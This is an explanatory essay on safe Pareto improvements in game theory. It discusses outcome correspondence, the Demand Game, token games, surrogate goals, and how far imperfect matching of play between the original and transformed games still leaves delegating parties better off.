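# Approximate outcome correspondence and the safety of safe Pareto improvements

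## What does a safe Pareto improvement assume about how games are played?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a strategic interaction that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the original interaction would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) named and first formalized this game-theoretic idea. Its main example is a dispute that might end in a war neither side wants. The two sides agree beforehand to settle it by a different contest, with the same winners and losers but no war. Much of the later interest has come from people worried about conflict between AI systems, including the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that published an agenda on SPIs in 2026.

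Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are attractive because the parties don't have to forecast how the original game would have ended. They need to assume instead that whatever they would have done in the original game, they will do the matching thing in the new one. An SPI's safety depends entirely on this assumption, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call outcome correspondence and define as holding with certainty.

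### Games, representatives and the trouble with forecasts

In a normal-form game, each player picks an action without seeing what the others pick. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player. A table lists each player's utility at each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes more. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for every player, and a strict Pareto improvement if it is also better for at least one player. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome strictly improves on it.

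Some games are easy to predict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so it *strictly dominates* cooperating. Both players defect, and both would gain from a binding deal to cooperate. Everyone can see that the deal is an improvement because everyone agrees on what would happen without it.

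Other games have no such obvious answer. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, and many games have several. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. It is an equilibrium for either driver to swerve while the other goes straight, and the payoffs alone give no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other. Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing among equilibria, but none is generally accepted. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls this choice "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

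The original players, or principals, delegate the game to representatives, who may be people or AI agents, and by default tell them to play it as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives have no conflicting aims of their own, so the principals need not worry that they will shirk or cheat. The principals delegate because the representatives are better at this sort of decision, which also makes it hard for the principals to predict the result. The principals may be unable to assign any probabilities to how the representatives will play by default, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

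If the principals did have probabilities, and shared them, they could gain more easily by computing what each expects from default play, finding a lottery over good outcomes that is better for everyone, and committing to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this can easily fail even when the players do have beliefs. Suppose each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve. Then neither will accept a coin toss over who swerves, since each expects to do better without it. Asking the players for their beliefs won't solve this, because a driver who privately expects to lose has an incentive to claim otherwise.

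Oesterheld and Conitzer's answer is to demand improvement with certainty. They write Γ for the original game and Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would produce in it, which the principals treat as a random variable of unknown distribution. A transformed game Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty,

where u measures what the *principals* care about, whatever the representatives have been told to care about. The SPI is strict if, with positive probability, at least one player ends up better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer justify the demand by analogy with dominance. A principal can imagine many models of how the representatives think. With no probabilities over those models, the uncontroversial reason to prefer one game to another is that it does at least as well under all of them and better under some.

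### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army, which makes four actions: demand with military (DM), refrain with military (RM), demand by sending only the leader (DL), and refrain with no army (RL). The 2021 version by Oesterheld and Conitzer has these payoffs, Aliceland's first:

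| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An unarmed country facing an armed one gets invaded, so neither country will leave its army at home. RM strictly dominates both DL and RL. (Oesterheld and Conitzer write that DM does too, but against an opposing DM it only ties with them at −5. One dominating action is enough, so nothing turns on this, and in a draft of December 2021 by Oesterheld and Conitzer, where war costs 3 instead of 5, the tie disappears.)

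The remaining top-left corner is a version of Chicken. If one side demands and the other refrains, they get 2 and 0 respectively. If both refrain, each gets 1. If both demand, there is war. The game has two equilibria in which one side demands and the other refrains, and a third in which each side demands with probability 1/6, for an expected payoff of 5/6 each and a 1-in-36 chance of war. Someone sure that the representatives would play the third equilibrium could propose that both sides refrain, so that each gets 1. But if Aliceland expects to win the standoff and get 2, it will reject the proposal.

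Banning armies is not, on its own, a safe Pareto improvement. Without armies, the countries play the bottom-right corner of the table. There, a country that demands gets 1 if the other also demands and 2 if the other refrains, while a country that refrains gets 0 or 1, respectively. Demanding therefore dominates, so both representatives demand and each country gets 1 for certain. This avoids war, but a country that would have got 2 by default is now worse off. Whether the ban is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on how the original game would have been played.

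Oesterheld and Conitzer's transformed game adds a second instruction. The representatives may choose only DL or RL, *and* they must treat a clash of leaders as though it were a war, at −5 each. A contract could do this by paying them according to those numbers. The representatives then face the same standoff as before, with the same temptations and the same fear, while their principals live with the real consequences:

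| Default outcome | Principals' payoffs | Matching outcome, no armies | Representatives' payoffs | Principals' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM (war) | −5, −5 | DL, DL | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the representatives play the new game as they would have played the old one, the country that would have won still wins, and what would have been a war becomes a diplomatic embarrassment. The countries gain only in the first of the four rows, where they avoid war.

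Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against a neighbour that had promised not to have one. Oesterheld and Conitzer handle this with conditional commitments such as "if your instruction is the same as mine, my representative plays the new game; otherwise my representative plays DM". More generally, they prove that such commitments can make any SPI an equilibrium of the game in which players choose their instructions, provided that default play gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

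### Outcome correspondence

The phrase "play the new game as they would have played the old one" needs a precise form. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome *a* of the original game a set Φ(*a*) of outcomes of the transformed game. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ∼Φ Γ′ when

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the representatives would have played *a* in Γ, the outcome of Γ′ is certain to be in the set Φ(*a*). If Φ(*a*) has a single member, that member is the outcome of Γ′ whenever *a* would have happened in Γ. If Φ(*a*) is empty, the representatives never play *a* in Γ. If Φ(*a*) is the full set of outcomes of Γ′ for every *a*, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help compare the two games. Correspondences can also be reversed, and they can be combined. A correspondence from Γ to a second game and one from the second game to a third together give a correspondence from Γ to the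 third.

A correspondence Γ ∼Φ Γ′ is a claim about how the representatives play the two games. Whether it is true depends on who the representatives are, however similar the payoff tables look.

A correspondence Φ is *Pareto-improving* if, for every outcome *a* of Γ, every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good for every principal as *a*. Oesterheld and Conitzer's central theorem is that Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some Pareto-improving correspondence links Γ to Γ′. If there is such a correspondence, the outcome of Γ′ lies in Φ(Π(Γ)), so it is at least as good for everyone as Π(Γ), and Γ′ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose Γ′ is an SPI, and let Φ(*a*) be the set of all outcomes of Γ′ that are at least as good for everyone as *a*. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. Because Γ′ is an SPI, its outcome is always at least as good for everyone as Π(Γ), so it always lies in Φ(Π(Γ)).

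The second half is arguably trivial, since its Φ is the definition of an SPI rewritten as a rule. The theorem is still useful, because it shows that anyone who asserts that a change is an SPI is committed to some claim about how play in one game relates to play in another. The exceptions are uninteresting. If a game has one outcome that everybody prefers to all the others, the principals can commit to that outcome without assuming anything about the representatives, but in the Demand Game they do need some assumptions.

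### Two assumptions about play

Oesterheld and Conitzer get their correspondences from two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting one from the game leaves their play unchanged. Formally, Φ sends every outcome that contains the deleted action to the empty set and every other outcome to itself. Because correspondences can be chained, the deletion can be repeated. Deleting one action may make others strictly dominated, and these can be deleted in turn until no strictly dominated actions remain. The resulting game is called the *reduced* game.

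Game theorists have seldom objected to deleting dominated actions in this way, but it isn't always justified. Representatives who can make binding commitments, or who will meet again, may have good reason to play a dominated action, as people do when they cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The claim that deletion changes nothing also rules out a representative who favours an action because it dominates many others.

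The assumption also cannot cover *weak* dominance, where one action is never worse than another and sometimes better. In some games, deleting weakly dominated actions in different orders leaves different single outcomes. An assumption that covered both orders would imply that two different outcomes are each certain to occur, which is a contradiction. Strict dominance avoids this problem because every order of deletion ends at the same reduced game.

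The second assumption carries more of the weight. Two games are *isomorphic* if they become identical once the actions are relabelled and each player's payoffs are rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by a constant. So if φ is the relabelling, there are numbers mᵢ > 0 and bᵢ for each player *i* such that

u′ᵢ(φ(*a*)) = mᵢuᵢ(*a*) + bᵢ for every outcome *a*.

Someone who maximises expected utility ranks all gambles in the same order before and after such a change, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days has the higher average temperature. Every equilibrium of one game is therefore an equilibrium of the other after relabelling. The assumption adds to this mathematical result that if two reduced games Γ and Γ′ are isomorphic, the representatives play them isomorphically, so that φ(Π(Γ)) = Π(Γ′) for some isomorphism φ.

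The mathematics doesn't establish the assumption because it leaves open which equilibrium the representatives will choose. Both the armed and the unarmed standoff have an equilibrium in which Alice wins and one in which Bob wins. The payoff tables don't rule out representatives who settle on the first when there are armies and on the second when there aren't. The argument for the assumption is that the payoffs give them no reason to do so. If the tables agree and contain everything relevant to the choice, the choices should agree too. Critics can answer that labels and context do influence people's choices (Thomas Schelling's "focal points"). Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that no such context affects the decision.

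The words "some isomorphism" are there because of games like Rock–Paper–Scissors, which is isomorphic to itself if you turn Rock into Paper, Paper into Scissors and Scissors into Rock. If play had to respect every isomorphism, a player who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper. The principals don't need to know which isomorphism their representatives follow, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, then all of them are.

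Given both assumptions, we can connect the Demand Game to the transformed game in two steps. First, we delete DL and RL for both countries, which leaves the armed standoff. Second, we use the fact that the armed standoff is isomorphic to the transformed game, with DM relabelled as DL, RM relabelled as RL, and the representatives' payoffs unchanged (m = 1, b = 0). Once we combine the two steps and check the four rows of the table above, the SPI follows from the theorem.

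Oesterheld and Conitzer argue informally that a representative could satisfy both assumptions by playing from a book. Each page shows one reduced game, with numbered actions, and specifies one action to take. Every reduced game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page, so the book will generally need infinitely many pages. To play a game, the representative first deletes dominated actions until none are left, then finds the page with the isomorphic game, matches up the actions, and takes the one that corresponds to the action specified on the page. If the actions can be matched up in more than one way, all representatives choose a matching by the same fixed procedure.

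Such representatives meet the first assumption because a game reduces to the same game with or without a dominated action, and so leads to the same page. They meet the second because isomorphic games share a page. Alice and Bob may own different editions, with different advice, so war remains possible. If both editions prescribe the demanding action on the page for the standoff, Alice and Bob fight in the original game and clash harmlessly in the transformed one.

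The book always gives the same advice for the same game, and the argument depends on this. Suppose Alice and Bob instead rolled new dice each time, demanding with probability 1/6 in either version of the standoff. The odds would be the same in both games, but Alice could easily win in one and lose in the other, so their outcomes would no longer be linked with certainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for randomness by assuming that any random choice was made when the book was printed and has been fixed since. The argument shows that the two assumptions don't contradict each other, but it isn't evidence that any real negotiator, human or machine, plays like this.

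### Token games and Chicken with Concede

In the Demand Game, the principals change what their representatives want, which can reassure the other side only if the other side can check it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that checking seems to require a good deal of insight into how the representative decides, and that it looks hopeless when the people making the decision are the ones with a stake in it. They work with commitments that an outsider can verify afterwards from the players' actions. One example is a *token game*, in which the players each write a symbol on a piece of paper and reveal them at the same time. The players have committed in advance to take particular real actions for each combination of symbols, and this gives the otherwise meaningless symbols their payoffs.

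Oesterheld and Conitzer had already used token games, but in theirs the representatives' payoffs over the tokens could differ from the principals'. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, the token payoffs are the principals' real payoffs, so the principals can play for themselves.

Their example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* is Chicken with Concede. Both players can Dare or Swerve, and Player 2 has a third action, Concede:

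| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives Player 2 nothing, and swerving gives 1 or 3, so Concede is strictly dominated and drops out. It matters all the same. An outcome with Concede in it is worth 8 in total, while the best that the two players can reach without it is 6. Player 2 would never choose to concede unprompted, but may well agree to do so in return for a share of the proceeds. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players commit to such side payments. The token game that they build has two symbols per player, TD ("token Dare") and TS ("token Swerve"):

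| Default outcome | Payoffs | Token outcome | Payoffs | What the players have committed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | TD, TD | −2, −2 | Draw lots: (Dare, Dare) with probability 5/12, (Swerve, Swerve) with 7/12 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | TD, TS | 5, 3 | Play (Dare, Concede); Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | TS, TD | 3, 5 | Play (Dare, Concede); Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | TS, TS | 4, 4 | Play (Dare, Concede); Player 1 pays 4 |

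For both players, every payoff *v* in the original has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 turns into −2, 5 stays at 5, 1 turns into 3 and 3 turns into 4. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the reduced original. In the mixed equilibrium of both games, each player dares with probability 1/6. If the two players treat the tokens as they would have treated the cars, each ends up at least as well off as in the original. Each gains 7 if both dare and 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gains 2 and the other gains nothing.

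A clash still gives each player −2, and the players do clash in five cases out of twelve. This is the drawback of letting them play for real payoffs. Suppose they agreed instead on 4 each for a double TD. Then TD would beat TS against either symbol (4 to 3, and 5 to 4), both players would choose it, and whoever would have won 5 in the original game would get only 4. The ban on armies has the same problem. The Demand Game avoids it because its representatives fear a clash that does their principals no harm.

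### Simple SPIs

Some SPIs don't require matching moves between the two games. In a *simple SPI*, once dominated actions are removed from both games, every possible outcome of the transformed game is at least as good for everyone as every possible outcome of the original, and better for somebody in at least one comparison. The standard example is the deal to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which replaces mutual defection, the only possible default outcome, with something better for both players. A simple SPI relies only on the trivial correspondence, which links every outcome of one reduced game to every outcome of the other, so it holds however inconsistently the representatives choose among undominated actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that, under the two assumptions, every SPI either is simple or has reduced games that are isomorphic in a Pareto-improving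 way.

Neither of the running examples has a simple SPI, which would have to give each player at least the most they could win by default. In Chicken with Concede, that is 5 for each player, but no outcome is worth more than 8 in total. In the Demand Game, it is 2 for each country, but no outcome totals more than 2. When players are competing over who gets the better share, usually no outcome gives both of them their best default payoff, so they are left with the kind of SPI that depends on matched play.

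### Surrogate goals

The idea is older than the formal theory. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work at the Center in 2016, and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann introduced the term *surrogate goal*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the principal values. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares it to a "honeypot". For instance, one might build an agent that minds somebody burning money exactly as much as it would mind that person spending the same money on hurting its principal. An extortionist can then get the same response by threatening to burn the money, and carrying out that threat would not harm the principal.

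The harmless clash in the Demand Game stands in for war in the same way. A surrogate goal, however, changes only one agent, while the other side carries on as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an SPI *unilateral*. It works only if the agent concedes to threats against the surrogate just as it would have conceded to threats against its real goal, so outcome correspondence becomes a requirement on how somebody builds the agent.

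## What could it mean for play to match approximately?

Nobody who builds or hires a representative can be certain that it will treat a transformed game exactly as it would have treated the original. The published theory gives no version of outcome correspondence for near misses, but its definitions suggest several ways to loosen it. A correspondence might leave some room over which outcome follows from which. It might fail without ever costing anyone much. Or it might hold nearly always and fail badly the rest of the time. In the notation of the exact theory, where Π(Γ) is the outcome of the original game and Π(Γ′) the outcome of the transformed one, these ideas become four conditions:

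| Relaxation | Condition | What the players can still count on |
|---|---|---|
| Wider correspondence | Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty, where Φ(*a*) may contain several outcomes | Nobody loses, provided every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good for everyone as *a* |
| Payoff slack δ | uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) − δ for every player *i*, with certainty | Nobody loses more than δ |
| Mismatch probability ε | Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with probability at least 1 − ε, where Φ is Pareto-improving | Nobody loses, with probability at least 1 − ε |
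| Slack and mismatch together | With probability at least 1 − ε, uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) − δ for every player *i* | Nobody loses more than δ, with probability at least 1 − ε |

Only the wider correspondence can keep the original promise. The other three replace it with a weaker one.

### Wider correspondences

The exact theory already allows a loose match, because Φ(*a*) is a set. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a true correspondence remains true when it is made less precise. If Γ ∼Φ Γ′, and Ξ(*a*) contains everything in Φ(*a*) for each *a*, then Γ ∼Ξ Γ′. The widest such Ξ is the trivial correspondence. The SPI guarantee still holds after widening as long as, for each default outcome *a*, every outcome in Ξ(*a*) is an improvement on *a*.

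Widening the correspondence sometimes leaves the payoff guarantee unchanged. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld state the isomorphism assumption with a Φ that combines the outcome mappings from every isomorphism between two games. For two copies of Rock–Paper–Scissors, a tie on Rock may then correspond to a tie on Rock, Paper or Scissors, which all give the same payoffs.

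Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a related case in which Aliceland has a second way of sending its army to demand the desert, DM′, which gives both countries the same payoffs as DM whenever Bobbesia is armed. With only their two usual assumptions, they cannot derive a non-trivial SPI for this game. They can derive the usual SPI if they also assume that one of two duplicate actions can be removed, with the remaining action representing both.

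The correspondence can be looser when the default outcome is bad for both players than when one of them would have won. In Chicken with Concede, a crash, at −9 each, can be replaced by any of the four token outcomes without making either driver worse off. Mutual swerving, at 3 each, can be replaced by any of them except a double TD. But when one driver would have won 5, only the exactly matching token outcome gives that driver 5 again.

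A correspondence can also be plausible and too wide to be of use. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in their 2025 paper. Two players each choose a high or a low action. They get 8 each if both go high and 7 each if both go low. If they differ, the high player gets 0 and the low player 4. A second game changes some payoffs by 1, always in favour of going high:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
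| **High** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that any player who would have chosen the high action in the first game will choose it in the second, while a player who would have chosen the low action might now choose either. This seems sensible, but it allows a default outcome of 7 each to become 1 and 3 if Player 1 switches to the high action and Player 2 does not. So even if the correspondence is certain to hold, it doesn't make the second game an SPI on the first.

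### Small losses and rare failures

Payoff slack limits how much a player can lose when play fails to match. In the Demand Game this limit is low even if the representatives' play in one game is unrelated to their play in the other. Once the dominated actions are removed, a country gets at most 2 by default and at least 0 without armies, so δ = 2 holds without any matching. With δ = 1, the only mismatch that still matters is one where a country that would have won the desert loses it to the other. In Chicken with Concede the corresponding limit is 7, because a driver who would have won 5 might end up in a token clash at −2.

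Slack can be necessary even when the moves match perfectly. Suppose a bank charges the payer 0.1 for each side payment in the token game. The driver who would have won 5 then gets 4.9, even though both players chose the right symbols. The error is in the payoffs, so matching play more closely won't remove it.

A single δ for all players makes sense only once the units of their utilities are fixed. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten doesn't change that player's preferences, but the player's slack has to grow tenfold too. If utilities can't be compared across players, each player needs a separate δᵢ.

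A bound ε on the probability of a mismatch limits how often the correspondence fails, but not how much harm each failure does. How large an ε the players can accept therefore depends on the payoffs. It also matters which outcomes the failures affect. Suppose Player 1 would win the original game only 5 times in 100. With a mismatch probability of 5 percent, the token game could go wrong every one of those times. A stricter condition rules this out by requiring that, for each default outcome *a* that could occur, the probability of a mismatch, given that *a* would have happened, is at most ε. This condition suits principals who have no probabilities for default play, since it doesn't depend on how likely each *a* is. It implies the looser condition whatever those probabilities are.

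The relaxations also differ in how much the principals must believe. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 version of the dominance argument for SPIs, each possible state of the world assigns every game an outcome consistent with the assumptions about correspondence. If Φ is wide but Pareto-improving, there are more states to consider, but the argument still holds. With payoff slack, it holds up to a loss of δ. Neither case requires probabilities.

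The safety guarantee fails if there is some probability of a mismatch, because in some states the original game would have been better. The principals then have to weigh those states against the rest, which SPIs were supposed to make unnecessary. They still have an easier task than someone who has to forecast the original game, since they only need to estimate the probability of a match and don't need to know who would have won.

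### The outcome that never happens

An outcome correspondence relates the outcomes of two games, but only one of the games is ever played. If Aliceland and Bobbesia ban armies, for example, they never find out whether they would otherwise have gone to war. A mismatch probability therefore concerns both what happens in one game and what would have happened in the other. Stating it requires a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability that the representatives would produce *a* in Γ and *a*′ in Γ′, for every pair of outcomes *a* and *a*′.

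The pair of outcomes is well defined when the representatives are deterministic. Alice and Bob play from their books, which give a definite answer for each game, including the one they don't play. The principals don't know which books these are, and ε is the probability that the books' answers for the two games don't match.

Representatives who randomize are harder to deal with. If two agents each toss a coin to choose between two actions, and they play the same game twice, each agent repeats its own choice half the time. The two plays therefore have the same joint outcome only a quarter of the time. Across these plays, the game has a mismatch probability of 3/4 with itself, even though each outcome has the same probability in both plays. Less even odds help only a little. If both drivers in Chicken dare with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, two independent plays have the same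 outcome about 52 percent of the time.

Yet Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every game corresponds to itself. This holds because Π(Γ) stands for a single draw, and a draw always equals itself. They add in a note that a book meant for repeated use could contain a sequence of random actions for each game, like the RAND Corporation's published tables of random numbers. The correspondence then links what the next entry would produce in one game to what the same entry would produce in the other. An observer who watches Alice play with an army on Monday and without one on Tuesday sees the results of two different entries, which the correspondence doesn't link, and may record many mismatches even though the correspondence is exact.

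If the agent is a program, an experimenter can run one copy on each game with the same random seed, the number that fixes all of the program's chance choices. This produces real pairs, but the pairing can depend on trivial details. If one game's description is slightly longer and the program uses an extra random number while reading it, all its later choices may differ. The measured ε would then be high for an agent whose odds are identical in both games.

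"The outcome without an SPI" could also mean two things: the outcome if the other side had refused to take part, or the outcome if everyone had known from the start that it would refuse. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates the two. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not participated in the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known before choosing them that its counterpart wouldn't participate.

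DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known beforehand that the other side would stay out. The match is perfect if the baseline is what the agent demands without foreknowledge, but off by ten points if the baseline is what it would have demanded with foreknowledge. The agent might demand more without foreknowledge because it expects an SPI to soften any conflict, which gives it less reason to be modest. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though the precise argument for it remains unclear. A claim such as "the mismatch probability is 5 percent" has no definite meaning without a specified baseline.

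### Matching frequencies

Since nobody can observe the pairs directly, it is tempting to compare frequencies instead. Play the original game many times and the transformed game many times, relabel the outcomes, and see whether each one comes up equally often. Suppose for simplicity that Φ links each outcome of Γ to exactly one outcome of Γ′. Let *p*(*a*′) be the probability that the default outcome is the one corresponding to *a*′, and *q*(*a*′) the probability that *a*′ occurs in the transformed game. The usual measure of the gap is the *total variation distance*,

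d = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*′) − *q*(*a*′)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes of Γ′. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

By a standard result in probability theory, the mismatch probability is at least this distance, d, however one pairs the two games' outcomes, and some pairing achieves exactly d. Such a pairing makes the two games agree on each outcome as often as the smaller of its two frequencies permits, then pairs off the remainder in any way.

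Suppose that in Chicken with Concede the representatives would produce each one-sided outcome half the time by default, for an average of 3 each. In the token game they produce each one-sided outcome 45 percent of the time and a double TD the other 10 percent. The overlap is 90 percent, so d is 0.1, and there is a joint distribution in which the match fails one time in ten.

This is enough for average payoffs, which depend on how often each outcome occurs in each game, not on the pairing. In the example, both players average 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4, compared with 4 from an exact match and 3 by default. Any bound on average payoffs that follows from a mismatch probability of ε therefore also holds if the total variation distance is at most ε, even if the true pairing is unknown or doesn't exist.

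Guarantees about single outcomes don't carry over when only the frequencies match. Suppose each one-sided outcome occurs half the time in both games, but the token game always reverses the winner. The frequencies match exactly and each player's average payoff rises from 3 to 4, but the correspondence fails every time, and the driver who would have won 5 gets 3 instead.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) introduces SPIs with a lottery that matches frequencies in this way. Two parties who would have gone to war over some territory agree to a lottery instead, and party A has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Both save the costs of fighting. Whether this is a guaranteed improvement depends on what counts as the default outcome. If the default is "a war with these odds",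 the lottery is certain to give both sides a higher expected payoff. If it is "a war that A wins", the improvement is not guaranteed, because A may lose the draw and end up with nothing.

Although nobody will ever observe the war that didn't happen, the distinction matters to a player who knows something about the particular dispute. A driver who has good reason to expect a win in today's game of Chicken gets little comfort from hearing that the token version produces the same share of winners over a hundred such games. That driver needs the frequencies to match in games like today's. Players who know only the odds care only about averages, so for them the distinction seems irrelevant.

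Sauerberg and Oesterheld come close to this requirement in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Besides assuming that isomorphic games produce corresponding outcomes, they assume that each player's *beliefs* about the two games correspond. In Chicken with Concede, a player who expects an average of *v* from the original game then expects 0.5*v* + 2.5 from the token game. This is at least *v* whenever *v* is no more than 5, the most that anyone can win by default. A player certain of winning expects 5 either way, and a player who expects to win half the time, with the other driver winning the rest, goes from 3 to 4. So the players can disagree completely about who would have won and all expect to do at least as well in the token game, without anyone pairing an actual outcome with a counterfactual one. However, this is only an improvement in expectation,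 given each player's own beliefs, and doesn't guarantee how things turn out.

Matching frequencies also falls outside what the theory can currently express. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that outcome correspondences cannot express the claim that players use mixed strategies. One would have to list every relevant mixture as a separate action, which they call cumbersome.

### Why each player's frequencies are not enough

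The frequencies of joint outcomes have to match. It would be easier to test each representative alone, by checking whether it dares in the original game as often as it plays TD in the token game. But this test can find a match where there is none, as in Chicken with Concede.

Suppose that by default the two representatives coordinate, perhaps because a traffic light signals one of them to go and the other to stop. Half the time Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves, and half the time it is the other way round. They never crash, and each gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average. In the token game, there is no traffic light. Each still picks the daring symbol half the time, but independently of the other, so all four token outcomes are equally likely and each player gets (−2 + 5 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 on average.

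Both players are worse off than by default. Yet every cell of the token table is at least as good for both of them as the corresponding cell of the original, and neither has changed how often it dares. What they have lost is the link between their choices:

| Average payoff to each player | Choices coordinated | Choices independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 3 | 0 |
| **Token game** | 4 | 2.5 |

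In either column, moving from the original game to the token game helps both players. The harm comes from moving down and to the right at once, a drop from 3 to 2.5. The total variation distance d reflects this. It is ½, because by default two outcomes have probability ½ each, and in the token game four outcomes have probability ¼ each.

If the representatives choose independently in both games, their separate frequencies determine the joint ones, so testing each representative's frequencies separately is enough. Separate tests can miss a difference in joint play when something outside the payoff table, such as a signal or a custom, helps the representatives coordinate in one game but is missing from the other.

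### Transforming strategies instead of games

DiGiovanni and colleagues define SPIs in a way that avoids part of the counterfactual problem. In their setting each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. An SPI is a function **f** that turns each player's program into a new one, such that, for *every* pair of programs **p**,

U(**f**(**p**)) ≥ U(**p**) for both players,

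and for at least one pair somebody does strictly better. U gives the payoffs that result when the programs run against each other.

The definition contains no Π and makes no assumption about how anyone selects an equilibrium. Because **f** takes the original strategies as inputs, nobody has to guess how the same representatives would behave in a second, relabelled game. If the new programs contain the old ones and can run them, as the paper's renegotiation programs do, they can compute the default outcome and then improve on it, so the default is no longer an unobserved counterfactual. DiGiovanni and colleagues use deterministic programs for simplicity. If the old programs randomized, the new ones would have to use the same random draws, or each might compute a different default.

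Other things have to match instead, including the program a player submits with and without **f**. The inequality compares **f**(**p**) with **p**, whatever **p** is. If a player submits a more aggressive program because **f** will soften the consequences, the result is still an improvement on that program's default, but perhaps not on what the player would have done without **f**. The agent that demands 60 percent of the pie where it would otherwise have demanded 50 has this problem, and correct computation inside the new program doesn't remove it.

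Other players' reactions also have to match. A player may meet a counterpart that won't renegotiate, or that insists on a different improvement. To show that players would still want to use renegotiation, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that when the two programs don't renegotiate with each other, the counterpart's program responds to the new program exactly as it would have responded to the old program it contains. They argue that there seems to be no reason to punish a program just for being willing to renegotiate. If a counterpart does punish it, the player can end up worse off than with the old program, even though both programs computed the default outcome correctly.

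## How large an error still leaves everyone better off?

A token game or a ban on armies can still be worthwhile if play sometimes fails to correspond to play in the original game, as long as the gains when it does correspond outweigh the losses when it doesn't. A short derivation from the definitions shows how much failure this allows.

### A bound on average payoffs

For a given player, let *v* be the payoff the player would have received by default, *w* the payoff at the corresponding outcome of the transformed game, and *x* the payoff the player actually receives in that game. The margin is *w* − *v*. Let *R* be the range of the player's true payoffs in the transformed game (the highest minus the lowest).

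If play matches, *x* equals *w*. If it doesn't, *x* can fall below *w* by at most *R*. Mismatches have probability at most ε, so

average of *x* ≥ average of *w* − ε*R*.

Subtracting the average default payoff from both sides gives

average gain ≥ average margin − ε*R*.

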